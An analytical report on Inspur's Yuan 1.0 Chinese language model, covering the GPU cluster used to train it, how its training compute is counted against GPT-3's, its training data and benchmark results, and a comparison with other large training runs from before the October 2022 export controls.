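# Inspur's Yuan 1.0 and Yuan 2.0 language models and the computing power behind them

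## Inspur, the race after GPT-3, and how training compute is counted

Yuan 1.0 is a Chinese-language text model that the server maker Inspur presented in Beijing in September 2021. It had 245.7 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, the American model that had prompted several Chinese organisations to build large language models. Inspur released Yuan 2.0, a family of smaller models, in November 2023. Between the two releases, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and then put Inspur on the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled American technology without a licence.

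Inspur's researchers published how many chips they used to train Yuan 1.0, how much text they trained it on and how close to full speed the chips ran. Those figures make the model a useful gauge of how much computing power a Chinese company could put into one training run before the controls, as long as the arithmetic is counted the same way for every model.

### Inspur

The name Inspur covers more than one company. The parent, Inspur Group, is based in Jinan, in eastern China. Its American lobbyists, registering with the Clerk of the House of Representatives, described it as a "hardware and software system integrator and service provider". The server business belongs to a separate company, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, which is listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange. It later renamed itself IEIT Systems and published Yuan 2.0 under that name. Yuan 1.0 came from the Inspur Artificial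 Intelligence Research Institute, and the Inspur press release announcing it carried the listed company's stock code.

In 2021, the technology news site TechNode described Inspur as state-owned and, citing the market research firm IDC, as the world's third-largest server maker. Another research firm, Gartner, ranked it second by shipments in the third quarter of that year, with 11.3% of the world total, according to an Inspur release (2021).

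Its position was stronger in AI servers, the machines that carry GPUs or similar chips for training and running neural networks. Statista's *Artificial intelligence (AI) server vendor market share worldwide* (2021) puts Inspur first in the first half of 2020 with 16.4%, ahead of Dell at just under 15% and HPE at close to 11%. Inspur supplied that figure itself, but IDC also ranked it first for 2021, in a market worth $18.8 billion, according to the full title of IDC's *Worldwide AI Server and Storage Infrastructure Market Shares, 2021*. Within China, Inspur claimed more than half of all AI server sales, again citing IDC.

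Inspur builds servers, but the chips that do the arithmetic in its fastest machines came from the American company Nvidia. According to an account on the trade site AIwire (2021), Inspur used the 500-watt version of Nvidia's A100 in MLPerf, an industry speed test for AI hardware. The chip ran so hot at full power that Inspur developed a liquid cooling system for it. One of Inspur's winning servers, the NF5488A5, was among the first on the market to use the A100. GPU servers made up 89% of China's spending on accelerated servers in 2022, according to Li's report on IDC data. That share measures server sales, not chip purchases, so it doesn't show how many GPUs Inspur bought from Nvidia.

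### What GPT-3 showed

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, or piece of text, from the tokens before it. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or, in Chinese, a character or short phrase. The network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

Until 2020, developers usually trained a model on a large body of general text and then fine-tuned it on thousands of labelled examples of each task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) tested whether making a model larger could make fine-tuning unnecessary. They trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, and gave it tasks purely as text, without changing its parameters. In zero-shot use, the model receives only an instruction. In few-shot use, the prompt also contains worked examples, typically 10 to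 100.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several. The best fine-tuned system in the comparison, which could look up documents, scored 68.0%. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-3 reached 86.4% with several examples, against a previous best of 68.0%. GPT-3 remained weak at some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

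Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and found that few-shot accuracy rose faster with size than zero-shot accuracy. Earlier in 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had shown in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and computation. GPT-3's results suggested that scaling up also produced new abilities. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a discussion among experts who found it remarkable that scale alone had produced these abilities. Several of them expected much larger models to be more capable still.

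GPT-3 was mainly a model for English, so Chinese organisations could not simply adopt it. Inspur gave two reasons why Chinese needed separate work: written Chinese has no spaces between words, and no large, clean collection of Chinese text existed to train on. Others had already started by October 2021, when *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared Inspur's model with ERNIE 3.0 and the 200-billion-parameter PanGu-α, and listed WuDao and M6 among the other large models that had followed GPT-3. Inspur probably had a commercial motive too, since a company that sells AI servers gains from showing that thousands of GPUs in such servers can train a very large model.

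These models were scaled up in two ways, which affects every comparison of their training compute. GPT-3 and PanGu-α are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Wu and colleagues call such a model a "singleton". WuDao and M6 are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their many sub-networks. Models of this design had already passed a trillion parameters. Inspur's press release called Yuan 1.0 the largest language model in the world, while Wu and colleagues claimed only that it was the largest singleton, which is more defensible. They also knew of no mixture of experts that anyone had tried in zero-shot or few-shot use, the ability they were after. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), published that March, still listed GPT-3 as the largest known dense language model.

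### Why training takes six operations per parameter per token

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point addition or multiplication. For a dense model, anyone who knows the number of parameters and training tokens can estimate the total closely.

Training alternates between two steps. In the forward pass the network reads tokens and makes predictions. Each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the network adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter per token. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters so that the predictions improve. It needs two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the activations, the intermediate values that the layers produced on the way forward. Each set costs about as much as a forward pass, so the backward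 pass adds four operations and brings the total to six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The estimate leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues give the omitted term for the forward pass as 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is the number of values that represent a token inside the model. GPT-3 has 96 layers, a context of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, which gives about 4.8 billion operations per token. This is a little over 1% of the 350 billion operations that the parameters account for, and far smaller than most other uncertainties in comparing training runs.

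Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of AI models, explains that for a mixture of experts the formula should use the number of parameters active for each token, not the total. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 10 billion of them at a time takes about as much computation per token as a dense model with 10 billion. It has almost six times as many parameters as GPT-3, but training it on the same text would take about a seventeenth of the computation.

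GPT-3 itself makes a convenient worked example. Brown and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens, which gives:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Numbers of this size are awkward, so researchers often use the PetaFLOP/s-day. One PetaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second, so a machine running at that speed for a day (86,400 seconds) performs 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Dividing 3.15 × 10^23 by that number gives about 3,646 PetaFLOP/s-days. Brown and colleagues published 3,640 because they used the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters.

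### Why recomputation raises the count to eight

The backward pass uses the activations from the forward pass, which take up a great deal of memory in a large model. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues at Nvidia, 2022) derives a formula for the amount. With GPT-3's dimensions, it gives about 2.9 gigabytes per layer for a single sequence of 2,048 tokens, or about 275 gigabytes over all 96 layers. The larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the parameters take up some of that.

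The usual remedy in 2021 was to throw most of the activations away. The system keeps only the input to each layer, which for GPT-3 cuts the 275 gigabytes to about 5. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the system runs that layer forward again to recover what it discarded. Over the whole model this amounts to a second forward pass, at two more operations per parameter per token:

compute with recomputation ≈ 8 × parameters × training tokens

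In theory the extra pass adds a third to the work. Korthikanti and colleagues measured 39% more time on one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, and 30–40% across their training runs. They cut the extra operations for a model of GPT-3's size to 2.7% by recomputing only the parts of each layer that take much memory but little arithmetic. Their method appeared in May 2022, eight months after Inspur presented Yuan 1.0.

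The factor of six counts the operations that a model's design requires and is better for comparing models, while the factor of eight counts the operations that the chips performed and is better for working out how long a cluster was busy. Brown and colleagues used six for GPT-3. Wu and colleagues used eight for both Yuan 1.0 and PanGu-α and compared the results with GPT-3's published total, which understates GPT-3's compute relative to the other two. Counted with recomputation, GPT-3 comes to about 4,860 PetaFLOP/s-days, a third more than the figure in that comparison.

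### Chips, utilisation and parallelism

Three chips recur in the large training runs of this period: Nvidia's V100, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3; its successor, the A100; and the Ascend 910, the Chinese company Huawei's own chip for training neural networks. Their theoretical peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic, which large training runs mostly use, are listed below in teraFLOP/s (one teraFLOP/s is a thousandth of a PetaFLOP/s).

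| Chip | Maker | Peak speed (teraFLOP/s) | Chips needed for one PetaFLOP/s at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Nvidia | 125 | 8.0 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 312 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 910 | Huawei | 256 | 3.9 |

The V100 figure is the one Epoch AI uses. The A100 figure comes from *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021). Huawei gave the Ascend figure when it launched the chip in 2019.

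No training run reaches these speeds, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak that a run achieves. According to Epoch AI, large runs typically achieve 30–50%. Narayanan and colleagues reached 44% on their smallest model and 52% on their largest, which had a trillion parameters and ran on 3,072 A100s.

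The choice between six and eight also affects utilisation, so a utilisation figure is hard to interpret without knowing which operations were counted. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that 1,024 A100s, each running at 140 teraFLOP/s, would train GPT-3 in 34 days. That speed is 45% of the A100's peak, but it includes the recomputed operations. Excluding them gives a utilisation of 34% for the same chips and the same 34 days.

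Published chip counts need similar care. Wu and colleagues wrote that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Brown and colleagues said only that they used part of a cluster that Microsoft provided, so fewer than 10,000 GPUs may have trained the model.

On a single V100, by Narayanan and colleagues' estimate, GPT-3 would have taken about 288 years to train. Developers therefore divide the work among many chips, and they do so in three ways at once:

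- Tensor parallelism splits each layer, so that several chips share the calculations within it.
- Pipeline parallelism splits the stack of layers, so that each group of chips handles a few layers and passes its results to the next group.
- Data parallelism copies the whole model, gives each copy a different part of the training data, and regularly combines what the copies have learned.

The speed of the connections between chips largely determines where each method is used. Tensor parallelism requires chips to exchange results several times in every layer, so Narayanan and colleagues advise keeping it inside one server, where eight GPUs share very fast links. Pipeline parallelism sends less data and can run over the slower network between servers. Copies of the model combine their results only once per batch of training data, so data parallelism can spread the work over the remaining chips.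 Multiplying the three degrees of splitting gives the total number of chips. For the trillion-parameter model, Narayanan and colleagues split each layer over 8 GPUs and the stack of layers into 64 stages, so one copy took up 512 GPUs and the full 3,072 held six copies.

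## Yuan 1.0 in 2021: the model, its GPU cluster and its compute budget

Wu and colleagues at Inspur trained Yuan 1.0 with all three kinds of parallelism and chose the model's dimensions to suit them. A language model of about 250 billion parameters can have many narrow layers or fewer wide ones, and they worked out which shape would keep the GPUs busiest.

### A model shaped by its cluster

Pipeline parallelism leaves some chips waiting. The system cuts each batch of training text into small pieces, called micro-batches, and sends them one after another through the stages of the pipeline. The last stage has nothing to do until the first piece reaches it. Relative to the time spent on useful work, the idle time is:

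idle time ≈ (pipeline stages − 1) ÷ micro-batches

Yuan 1.0 was split into 38 pipeline stages of two layers each, and each copy of the model processed 480 micro-batches per training step. Each stage's idle time therefore works out to 7.7% of its computing time. With the same number of micro-batches, a model with GPT-3's 96 layers would need 48 two-layer stages, and the idle time would rise to 9.8%.

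Using fewer, wider layers also reduces communication time relative to computing time. When several chips share a layer, the arithmetic grows roughly with the square of the layer's width, but the data they exchange grows only in proportion to the width. In Wu and colleagues' formula, the ratio of computing time to communication time rises with the width plus one-sixth of the sequence length. Going from GPT-3's width of 12,288 to Yuan 1.0's 16,384 raises this ratio by about a third.

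Inspur chose 76 layers for Yuan 1.0. Each layer has about 12 × width² parameters, so the layers hold 244.8 billion of the model's 245.7 billion parameters. Most of the remaining parameters represent the vocabulary.

Longer sequences also help, but attention's memory use grows with the square of their length. Wu and colleagues used sequences of 2,048 tokens, the same as GPT-3's, and saved memory by recomputing activations. That decision affects the later comparison of the two models' compute.

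Inspur's *“源1.0”大模型技术白皮书* (2022), a technical white paper on the model, describes how the parts fitted together:

- The eight GPUs in a server shared the calculations within each layer.
- A chain of 38 servers, with two layers on each, held one complete copy of the model.
- Seven such chains worked on different text at the same time.

Training used 266 servers with a total of 2,128 GPUs, each holding about 0.8 billion parameters. At every step, the seven copies of the model together processed 3,360 sequences, or 6.88 million tokens. Wu and colleagues kept the batch below 10 million tokens because very large batches can make training unstable.

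In *Yuan 2.0*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) published a breakdown of one Yuan 1.0 training step. Their formula predicted a step time of 44.33 seconds, and they measured an average of 46.20 seconds.

| Activity | Predicted time (seconds) | Share of step |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 36.68 | 82.7% |
| Waiting in the pipeline | 2.83 | 6.4% |
| Exchanging data within layers | 2.60 | 5.9% |
| Passing results between stages | 1.31 | 3.0% |
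| Combining the seven copies' results | 0.90 | 2.0% |

The design therefore limited waiting and communication to about 17% of the time. The run still reached just 45% of the GPUs' theoretical peak, mainly because each GPU did its arithmetic more slowly than the peak rate. Wu and colleagues estimated that even a single GPU, with no other chips to wait for, would reach only 55.4%.

In *大模型智算软件栈OGAI* (2023), a white paper on its software for large-model training, Inspur said it had rebuilt its job scheduler to start jobs on thousands of GPUs faster and added monitoring to keep long runs stable. It also claimed that since 2022 it had raised several customers' training runs from about 30% of peak performance to 50%, which makes the 45% reached in 2021 a good result by comparison.

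### The training text

The raw data for Yuan 1.0 was mostly web pages. Wu and colleagues took 866 terabytes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering 2017 to 2021. They added about 17 terabytes of public datasets from the Chinese search company Sogou, 4 terabytes of books and a small amount of encyclopedia text.

Very little of the web archive was Chinese. The researchers dropped every article that had fewer than 30 Chinese characters or was less than 60% Chinese by character count. This cut the web pages from 866 terabytes to 12.2 terabytes, or 1.4% of the original. They also compiled a list of 9,759 "sensitive words". For some of these words they deleted the whole article, and for others only the paragraph containing the word.

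A smaller language model then sorted what was left into good text, poor text and advertisements. Inspur collected the model's training examples with several automatic tests. One used a Chinese language model to measure how improbable each sentence was, which exposed garbled text. Another detected groups of nearly identical sentences, which were usually advertisements or website notices. The sorting removed about 2 terabytes, half of it advertising.

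The finished collection totaled 5 terabytes, over four-fifths of it from Common Crawl. The training run covered only 180 billion tokens, though Inspur advertised the full 5 terabytes as the amount of text used to train the model. If those tokens had covered the whole collection, each would have averaged 28 bytes, or about nine Chinese characters at the usual three bytes each. A token in Chinese is typically one or two characters long, so the model was probably trained on between a tenth and a fifth of the collection. Wu and colleagues wrote only that there was enough text to train the model without repeating any of it.

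### Yuan 1.0 used less compute than GPT-3

In its white paper, Inspur put the compute for Yuan 1.0 at 4,095 PetaFLOP/s-days and GPT-3's at about 3,640, a number it took from Wikipedia. By those figures, Yuan 1.0 used 12.5% more compute than GPT-3.

But only Inspur's total includes recomputation. Counted in OpenAI's way, Yuan 1.0 comes to:

6 × (245.73 × 10^9) × (180 × 10^9) = 2.65 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about 3,070 PetaFLOP/s-days, 16% less than GPT-3.

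| | Yuan 1.0 | GPT-3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billion) | 245.7 | 175 | +40% |
| Training tokens (billion) | 180 | 300 | −40% |
| Compute without recomputation (PetaFLOP/s-days) | 3,070 | 3,640 | −16% |
| Compute with recomputation (PetaFLOP/s-days) | 4,095 | 4,860 | −16% |

Yuan 1.0 was larger than OpenAI's GPT-3 but was trained on less text, and the reduction in text more than offset the increase in size, so its training required less computation. If OpenAI did not recompute activations, Inspur's chips may still have performed more operations in total, but only because Inspur did recompute them, which repeated part of the calculation.

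Before training Yuan 1.0, Wu and colleagues trained two models of about 13 billion parameters to compare designs, using 1,792 GPUs and 300 billion tokens for each. Each of these runs took about 270 PetaFLOP/s-days, excluding recomputation. Together with Yuan 1.0, the three runs took roughly 3,600 PetaFLOP/s-days, almost exactly as much as GPT-3 alone.

Inspur also chose to use its compute for more parameters instead of more training text. Yuan 1.0 was trained on about 0.7 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. By 2023, Wu and colleagues cited newer models, including Chinchilla and LLaMA, that had outperformed GPT-3 with fewer parameters and much more data. With hindsight, training a smaller model on more of the 5 terabytes would probably have been a better use of the same cluster.

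### The chips and the length of the run

Inspur disclosed the number of GPUs but not their type. Wu and colleagues also left out how long training took, who owned the cluster and where it was. The press release was no more specific, and the white paper referred only to "AI servers" and the cluster "we used". Inspur did not say that it trained the model on its own machines, though that would be a natural assumption.

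The type of chip can be inferred from the step time that Wu and colleagues published in 2023. The calculation has four steps:

1. Processing 6.88 million tokens takes 8 × 245.73 billion × 6.88 million operations, or 1.35 × 10^19. The extra work of attention raises this to about 1.38 × 10^19.
2. Dividing by 46.20 seconds gives the speed of the whole cluster, about 298 PetaFLOP/s.
3. Dividing by 2,128 gives 140 teraFLOP/s for each GPU.
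4. If 140 teraFLOP/s was 45% of the peak, the peak was about 311.

The A100's peak is 312 teraflops. The GPUs can't have been V100s, because the V100's peak of 125 teraflops is below the speed they sustained. Huawei's Ascend 910, with a peak of 256 teraflops, would have had to run at 55% of its peak, compared with 45% for the A100. Inspur's researchers also called their chips GPUs, and the Ascend is not a GPU.

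Two other figures support the A100. Combining the single-GPU estimate of 55.4% of peak with the 36.68 seconds of arithmetic per step gives a peak of 312 to 318 teraFLOP/s, depending on whether attention is included. This check comes from the same paper, so it is not fully independent. The other figure is the 140 teraFLOP/s per A100 in Narayanan and colleagues' estimate for GPT-3. Inspur has not confirmed the chip, but the A100 is the only one of the three that fits.

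Training on 180 billion tokens at 6.88 million tokens per step takes about 26,200 steps, or 14 days at the same 46.20 seconds per step. On 2,128 GPUs, that is roughly 714,000 GPU-hours. This estimate excludes any time lost to failures and restarts.

One press report, iNEWS's *245.7 billion parameters! The world's largest AI massive model "Source 1.0" released* (2021), stated the training time as 16 days of reading around the clock. The report is a machine translation of an article by the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan, and "Source" is a literal translation of "Yuan". It did not explain where the figure came from, but the figure is close to the calculated one. Two days of interruptions would account for the difference, as would an average speed nearer 39% of peak. Sixteen days would mean about 817,000 GPU-hours.

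Inspur published no cost for the run. Two weeks is a short run for a cluster of this size. At the same speed, the cluster could have delivered about 19,700 PetaFLOP/s-days without recomputation in 90 days, more than five times GPT-3's total. It is unknown whether Inspur could have had the machines for that long.

### Results on question answering and classification

Wu and colleagues compared Yuan 1.0 with two earlier Chinese models, PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0, on two sets of questions that the models had to answer without any supporting text. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer. The average combines exact match with F1, which gives partial credit for answers that partly overlap with the reference.

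| Model | WebQA, exact match | WebQA, average | CMRC2018, exact match | CMRC2018, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | 5.13 | 9.8 | 1.46 | 10.37 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 22.53 | 30.74 | 7.61 | 16.61 |
| Yuan 1.0 | 30.57 | 40.47 | 5.58 | 27.37 |

Yuan 1.0 was clearly ahead on WebQA. On CMRC2018 it had the best average score but gave fewer exact answers than ERNIE 3.0. Its F1 score was 49.17, so its answers often overlapped with the reference answers without matching them.

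Inspur gave more publicity to Yuan 1.0's result on ZeroCLUE, a leaderboard of the Chinese language-understanding benchmark CLUE for models that receive no worked examples. In its press release, Inspur announced that Yuan 1.0 had beaten the previous record by 18.3%. The white paper attributes this lead to the model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but the results that Wu and colleagues published show that the entry was one of the 13-billion-parameter models. It scored 59.024 against the earlier record of 49.881, which matches the 18.3% lead that Inspur announced. The other 13-billion-parameter model, after fine-tuning, topped FewCLUE, the companion leaderboard for learning from a few examples.

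The same applies to the claim that Yuan 1.0 surpassed humans at filling in Chinese idioms. The small model scored 87.5 and humans scored 87.1.

The large model does not appear to have been much better on these tasks. Wu and colleagues reported its zero-shot accuracy on three of them, before and after correcting for bias towards certain labels. A language model tends to assign higher probabilities to some labels whatever the input, so they divided each label's probability by its probability when the input was blank. They also expanded each label into five synonyms. The small model's figures include the same corrections.

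| Task | 13 billion parameters, corrected | 245.7 billion, uncorrected | 245.7 billion, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews, positive or negative | 88.1% | 54.3% | 86.9% |
| News headlines, 15 topics | 57.0% | 53.3% | 57.2% |
| Scientific papers, 67 subjects | 47.5% | 38.0% | 48.0% |

The correction affected accuracy far more than the size of the model did. On product reviews, it turned a result barely better than chance into a good one. The large model had nineteen times as many parameters as the small one and took over eleven times the compute to train, but its accuracy was almost the same. One possible reason is that the small model was trained on 300 billion tokens and the large one on only 180 billion.

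Size did help when the prompt contained examples. Inspur tested three models on the news headlines with three worked examples, trying every order of the examples. A model with billions of parameters got 26–32% right, depending on the order, one with tens of billions 44–55%, and one with hundreds of billions 53–58%. The largest model was also the least sensitive to the order. On a task with 118 categories, however, Wu and colleagues found that examples reduced Yuan 1.0's accuracy to near chance, probably because a few examples could not cover all the categories.

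### Could readers tell its writing from a person's?

Wu and colleagues tested whether readers could tell Yuan 1.0's writing from a person's. They picked 24 texts by the model, from two-line couplets to news articles, and compared them with human writing. Readers judged whether a person or a model had written each text. Across 83 valid questionnaires, readers were right 49.16% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Inspur claimed that the model's writing could pass the Turing test, but this test was much easier, because in a Turing test the judge can question both the person and the machine before trying to tell them apart.

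Accuracy varied widely by genre. According to Inspur, readers were right 62.31% of the time on poetry but only 42.12% on news. The news score is far enough below half to suggest that readers noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Most of the readers the researchers interviewed said they had assumed that a person wrote the better text. Because the researchers chose the samples themselves, the test shows that Yuan 1.0 could write convincing short texts, but not how often it did. It began to repeat itself in texts of more than 1,000 characters.

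Wu and colleagues also reported a final training loss of 1.64, compared with 1.73 for GPT-3 and 2.49 for PanGu-α. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Lower is better, but only among models that predict the same tokens, so these figures cannot be used to rank the three models. GPT-3 was trained mostly on English, and even two Chinese models can split the same sentence into different tokens.

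Yuan 1.0 was weak at mathematics. After Inspur fine-tuned it on about 42,000 school word problems, it solved 76.9% of a standard test set. The company called this the best result in its comparison, although an older model, RoBERTGen, had the same score and a specialised system cited in the same white paper had reached 84.4%. In 2023, Wu and colleagues acknowledged that Yuan 1.0 struggled with calculation, coding and deriving formulas, and blamed the small amount of such material in its training text.

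## Yuan 1.0 beside other large training runs before the October 2022 controls

Yuan 1.0 was one of the largest dense models of 2021 by parameter count, but it ranks much lower by training compute. The table compares it with six other large models published between April 2021 and October 2022, when the US export controls began.

| Model | Developer | Published | Chips | Number of chips | Compute without recomputation (10^23 FLOP) |
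|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Peng Cheng Laboratory, Huawei and partners (China) | April 2021 | Ascend 910 | 2,048, later 1,024 | 0.5 to 5.1 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | October 2021 (announced in September) | Probably A100 | 2,128 | 2.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | Microsoft and Nvidia (US) | October 2021 | A100 | Up to 4,480 | 8.6 |
| Gopher | DeepMind (UK) | December 2021 | Google TPU | 4,096 | 6.3 |
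| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory (China) | December 2021 | Ascend 910 and V100 | 1,920 (Ascend only) | 10, unconfirmed |
| PaLM | Google (US) | April 2022 | Google TPU | 6,144 | 25 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI (China) | August 2022 | A100 | 768 | 3.1 |

TPUs are Google's own AI chips. The figures for Gopher and PaLM and the compute figure for ERNIE 3.0 Titan come from Epoch AI's list of models and the hardware used to train them.

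### How reliable the figures are

Epoch AI lists 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP for Yuan 1.0, which is Inspur's figure of 4,095 PetaFLOP/s-days converted to single operations. Epoch AI enters developers' reported compute directly, so its figure includes Inspur's recomputation. Without recomputation, the total is 2.65 × 10^23 FLOP. The difference is small by the standards of such estimates, but it moves Yuan 1.0 from just above GPT-3 to just below it.

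Epoch AI's figure of 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP for Megatron-Turing is well supported. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary et al., 2022) gives the size of each of the 15 text sources and the number of times the model passed through it. Multiplying size by passes and adding the results gives 271 billion tokens, which yields the same FLOP figure for a model with 530 billion parameters. The chip count is less certain. Nvidia's Selene supercomputer had 4,480 A100s, but the paper reports training speeds only for 2,240 to 3,360 of them.

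PanGu-α is the least certain entry, because three ways of counting its training text disagree:

- The training steps and batch sizes that Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) published in *PanGu-α* imply 409 billion tokens.
- Their figures for passes through each text source imply 318 billion.
- Inspur's estimate of PanGu-α's compute, 796 PetaFLOP/s-days with recomputation, implies only about 42 billion.

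Wu and colleagues did not state the token count behind their estimate, which would mean PanGu-α took a fifth of Yuan 1.0's compute. The step counts imply that it took nearly twice as much, in which case Yuan 1.0 was not the largest Chinese run of its year. At 30% utilisation, PanGu-α's training would have taken about a week at the lower figure and a little over two months at the higher one, so running time doesn't rule out either.

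Epoch AI's figure for ERNIE 3.0 Titan is also hard to confirm. In *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) report training the 260-billion-parameter model on V100s at the search company Baidu and on Ascend chips at Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen. The figure of 1,920 chips comes from a test of how training speed grew with the size of the Ascend cluster. They evaluated the model while it was still in training. A total of 10^24 FLOP would mean training on about 640 billion tokens, which would take nearly 80 days on 1,920 Ascends at 30% utilisation. That total is plausible and would make Titan's training compute almost four times Yuan 1.0's.

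Chip counts are also a poor guide to training speed unless the software suits the chip. Sun and colleagues found that the Ascend took longer than a GPU to start work on small layers, which left the pipeline unbalanced. Dividing the model differently and adding 22% more chips more than doubled the training speed.

### The same chips for longer

Megatron-Turing is the closest foreign match to Yuan 1.0. Both are dense models published in October 2021, and both were trained on the same type of chip if the inference about Inspur's GPUs is right. Epoch AI dates Megatron-Turing to 11 October and Yuan 1.0 to 12 October. By those dates, Inspur's claim to have the largest singleton model was already out of date when its paper appeared, because Megatron-Turing had more than twice as many parameters.

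Inspur's 2,128 GPUs sustained about 140 teraFLOP/s each, compared with the 126, counting recomputation, that Smith and colleagues at Microsoft and Nvidia measured on 2,240 A100s. Part of the difference probably comes from batch size. Microsoft and Nvidia used 3.9 million tokens per step and Inspur used 6.9 million, so Microsoft and Nvidia had fewer micro-batches to keep each pipeline full. If each of their micro-batches held one sequence, as in Yuan 1.0, their idle time would have been equal to 14% of computing time, compared with 7.7% for Inspur.

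The runs differed mainly in how long the chips ran. At the speeds Smith and colleagues measured, training Megatron-Turing on 271 billion tokens would take 48 days on 2,240 GPUs, or 35 days on 3,360. Inspur's run took about 14 days of computing. Yuan 1.0 therefore used a little under a third of Megatron-Turing's compute, although Inspur's cluster could have matched that total in about 45 days.

The number of chips limits how much computing a developer can do per day, but the total depends just as much on the length of the run. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained GLM-130B on only 768 A100s, just over a third of Inspur's number of GPUs. Their run lasted from 6 May to 3 July 2022 and used 18% more compute than Inspur's. BLOOM, an open model from an international collaboration, took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP on 384 chips, according to Epoch AI.

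In 90 days, Inspur's cluster could have delivered 19,700 PetaFLOP/s-days, or about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is twice Megatron-Turing's total and about two-thirds of PaLM's, whereas Yuan 1.0's actual run used about a ninth of PaLM's. The 90-day figure optimistically assumes that nothing breaks. At the utilisation Zeng, Liu and colleagues reported, training on their 400 billion tokens should have taken about 47 days, but it took 58, and they mention numerous hardware failures. With losses on that scale, Inspur's cluster would have delivered closer to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, still well above Megatron-Turing's total.

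### Why Inspur may have stopped after two weeks

A chip shortage alone does not explain the short training run, because Inspur already had the chips working together at good speed. Wu and colleagues gave no reason for stopping at 180 billion tokens, so any explanation has to be inferred from the circumstances.

Limited access to the cluster is a likely reason the run was short. Large clusters usually have several users, and this constrained two of the other Chinese runs. Zeng, Ren and colleagues gave up half of their 2,048 chips midway through training PanGu-α so that other experiments could use them. The GLM-130B team had its cluster for 60 days and aimed to process as many tokens as it could in that time. If Inspur was borrowing machines, or using servers it had built for customers, it may have had only two or three weeks. Training its two 13-billion-parameter trial models would have added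 only about three days at the same speed per GPU.

Cost probably mattered less, though it can't be ruled out. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) estimates that a run of 10^23 FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at December 2023 cloud prices. On that basis, Yuan 1.0 cost around a million dollars, and a 90-day run would have cost several million. Prices in 2021 were probably higher. Inspur, a leading server maker, could have afforded the larger sum but would have needed a reason to spend it.

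Inspur may have had no reason to train Yuan 1.0 for longer. Its publicity was about the number of parameters, which further training does not increase. Inspur also sells AI servers, and two weeks of stable training on more than 2,000 GPUs was enough to demonstrate them.

Inspur might have had enough text to train Yuan 1.0 for 90 days without much repetition. That would have taken about 1.2 trillion tokens, and its 5-terabyte collection probably held between 0.9 and 1.8 trillion, judging by the share of it that the 180 billion tokens represent.

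### A smaller model would have made better use of the compute

In March 2022, DeepMind researchers published a result that changed how developers divide compute between parameters and text. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, but they trained it on far more text. It outperformed Gopher with a similar amount of compute, which Epoch AI puts at 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 6.3 × 10^23 for Gopher. The usual rule of thumb drawn from this work is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Inspur trained Yuan 1.0 on 0.7.

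The rule makes it possible to work out which model would have suited Inspur's budget. If the number of tokens is 20 times the number of parameters, then:

compute = 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

At DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the 2.65 × 10^23 operations used to train Yuan 1.0 would have been enough to train a model with about 47 billion parameters on 940 billion tokens. That model would have been a fifth of Yuan 1.0's size and needed about a fifth as much computation to run once trained. Inspur's text collection was probably just large enough to train it. DeepMind worked mainly with English, so the best ratio for Chinese text might differ, but hardly by enough to justify Yuan 1.0's 0.7 tokens per parameter.

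For a 90-day run, the same rule gives about 119 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, which is probably more text than Inspur's collection held. More time on the cluster would have helped until Inspur ran out of new text. After that, it would have needed more Chinese text, text in other languages or several passes through the same material.

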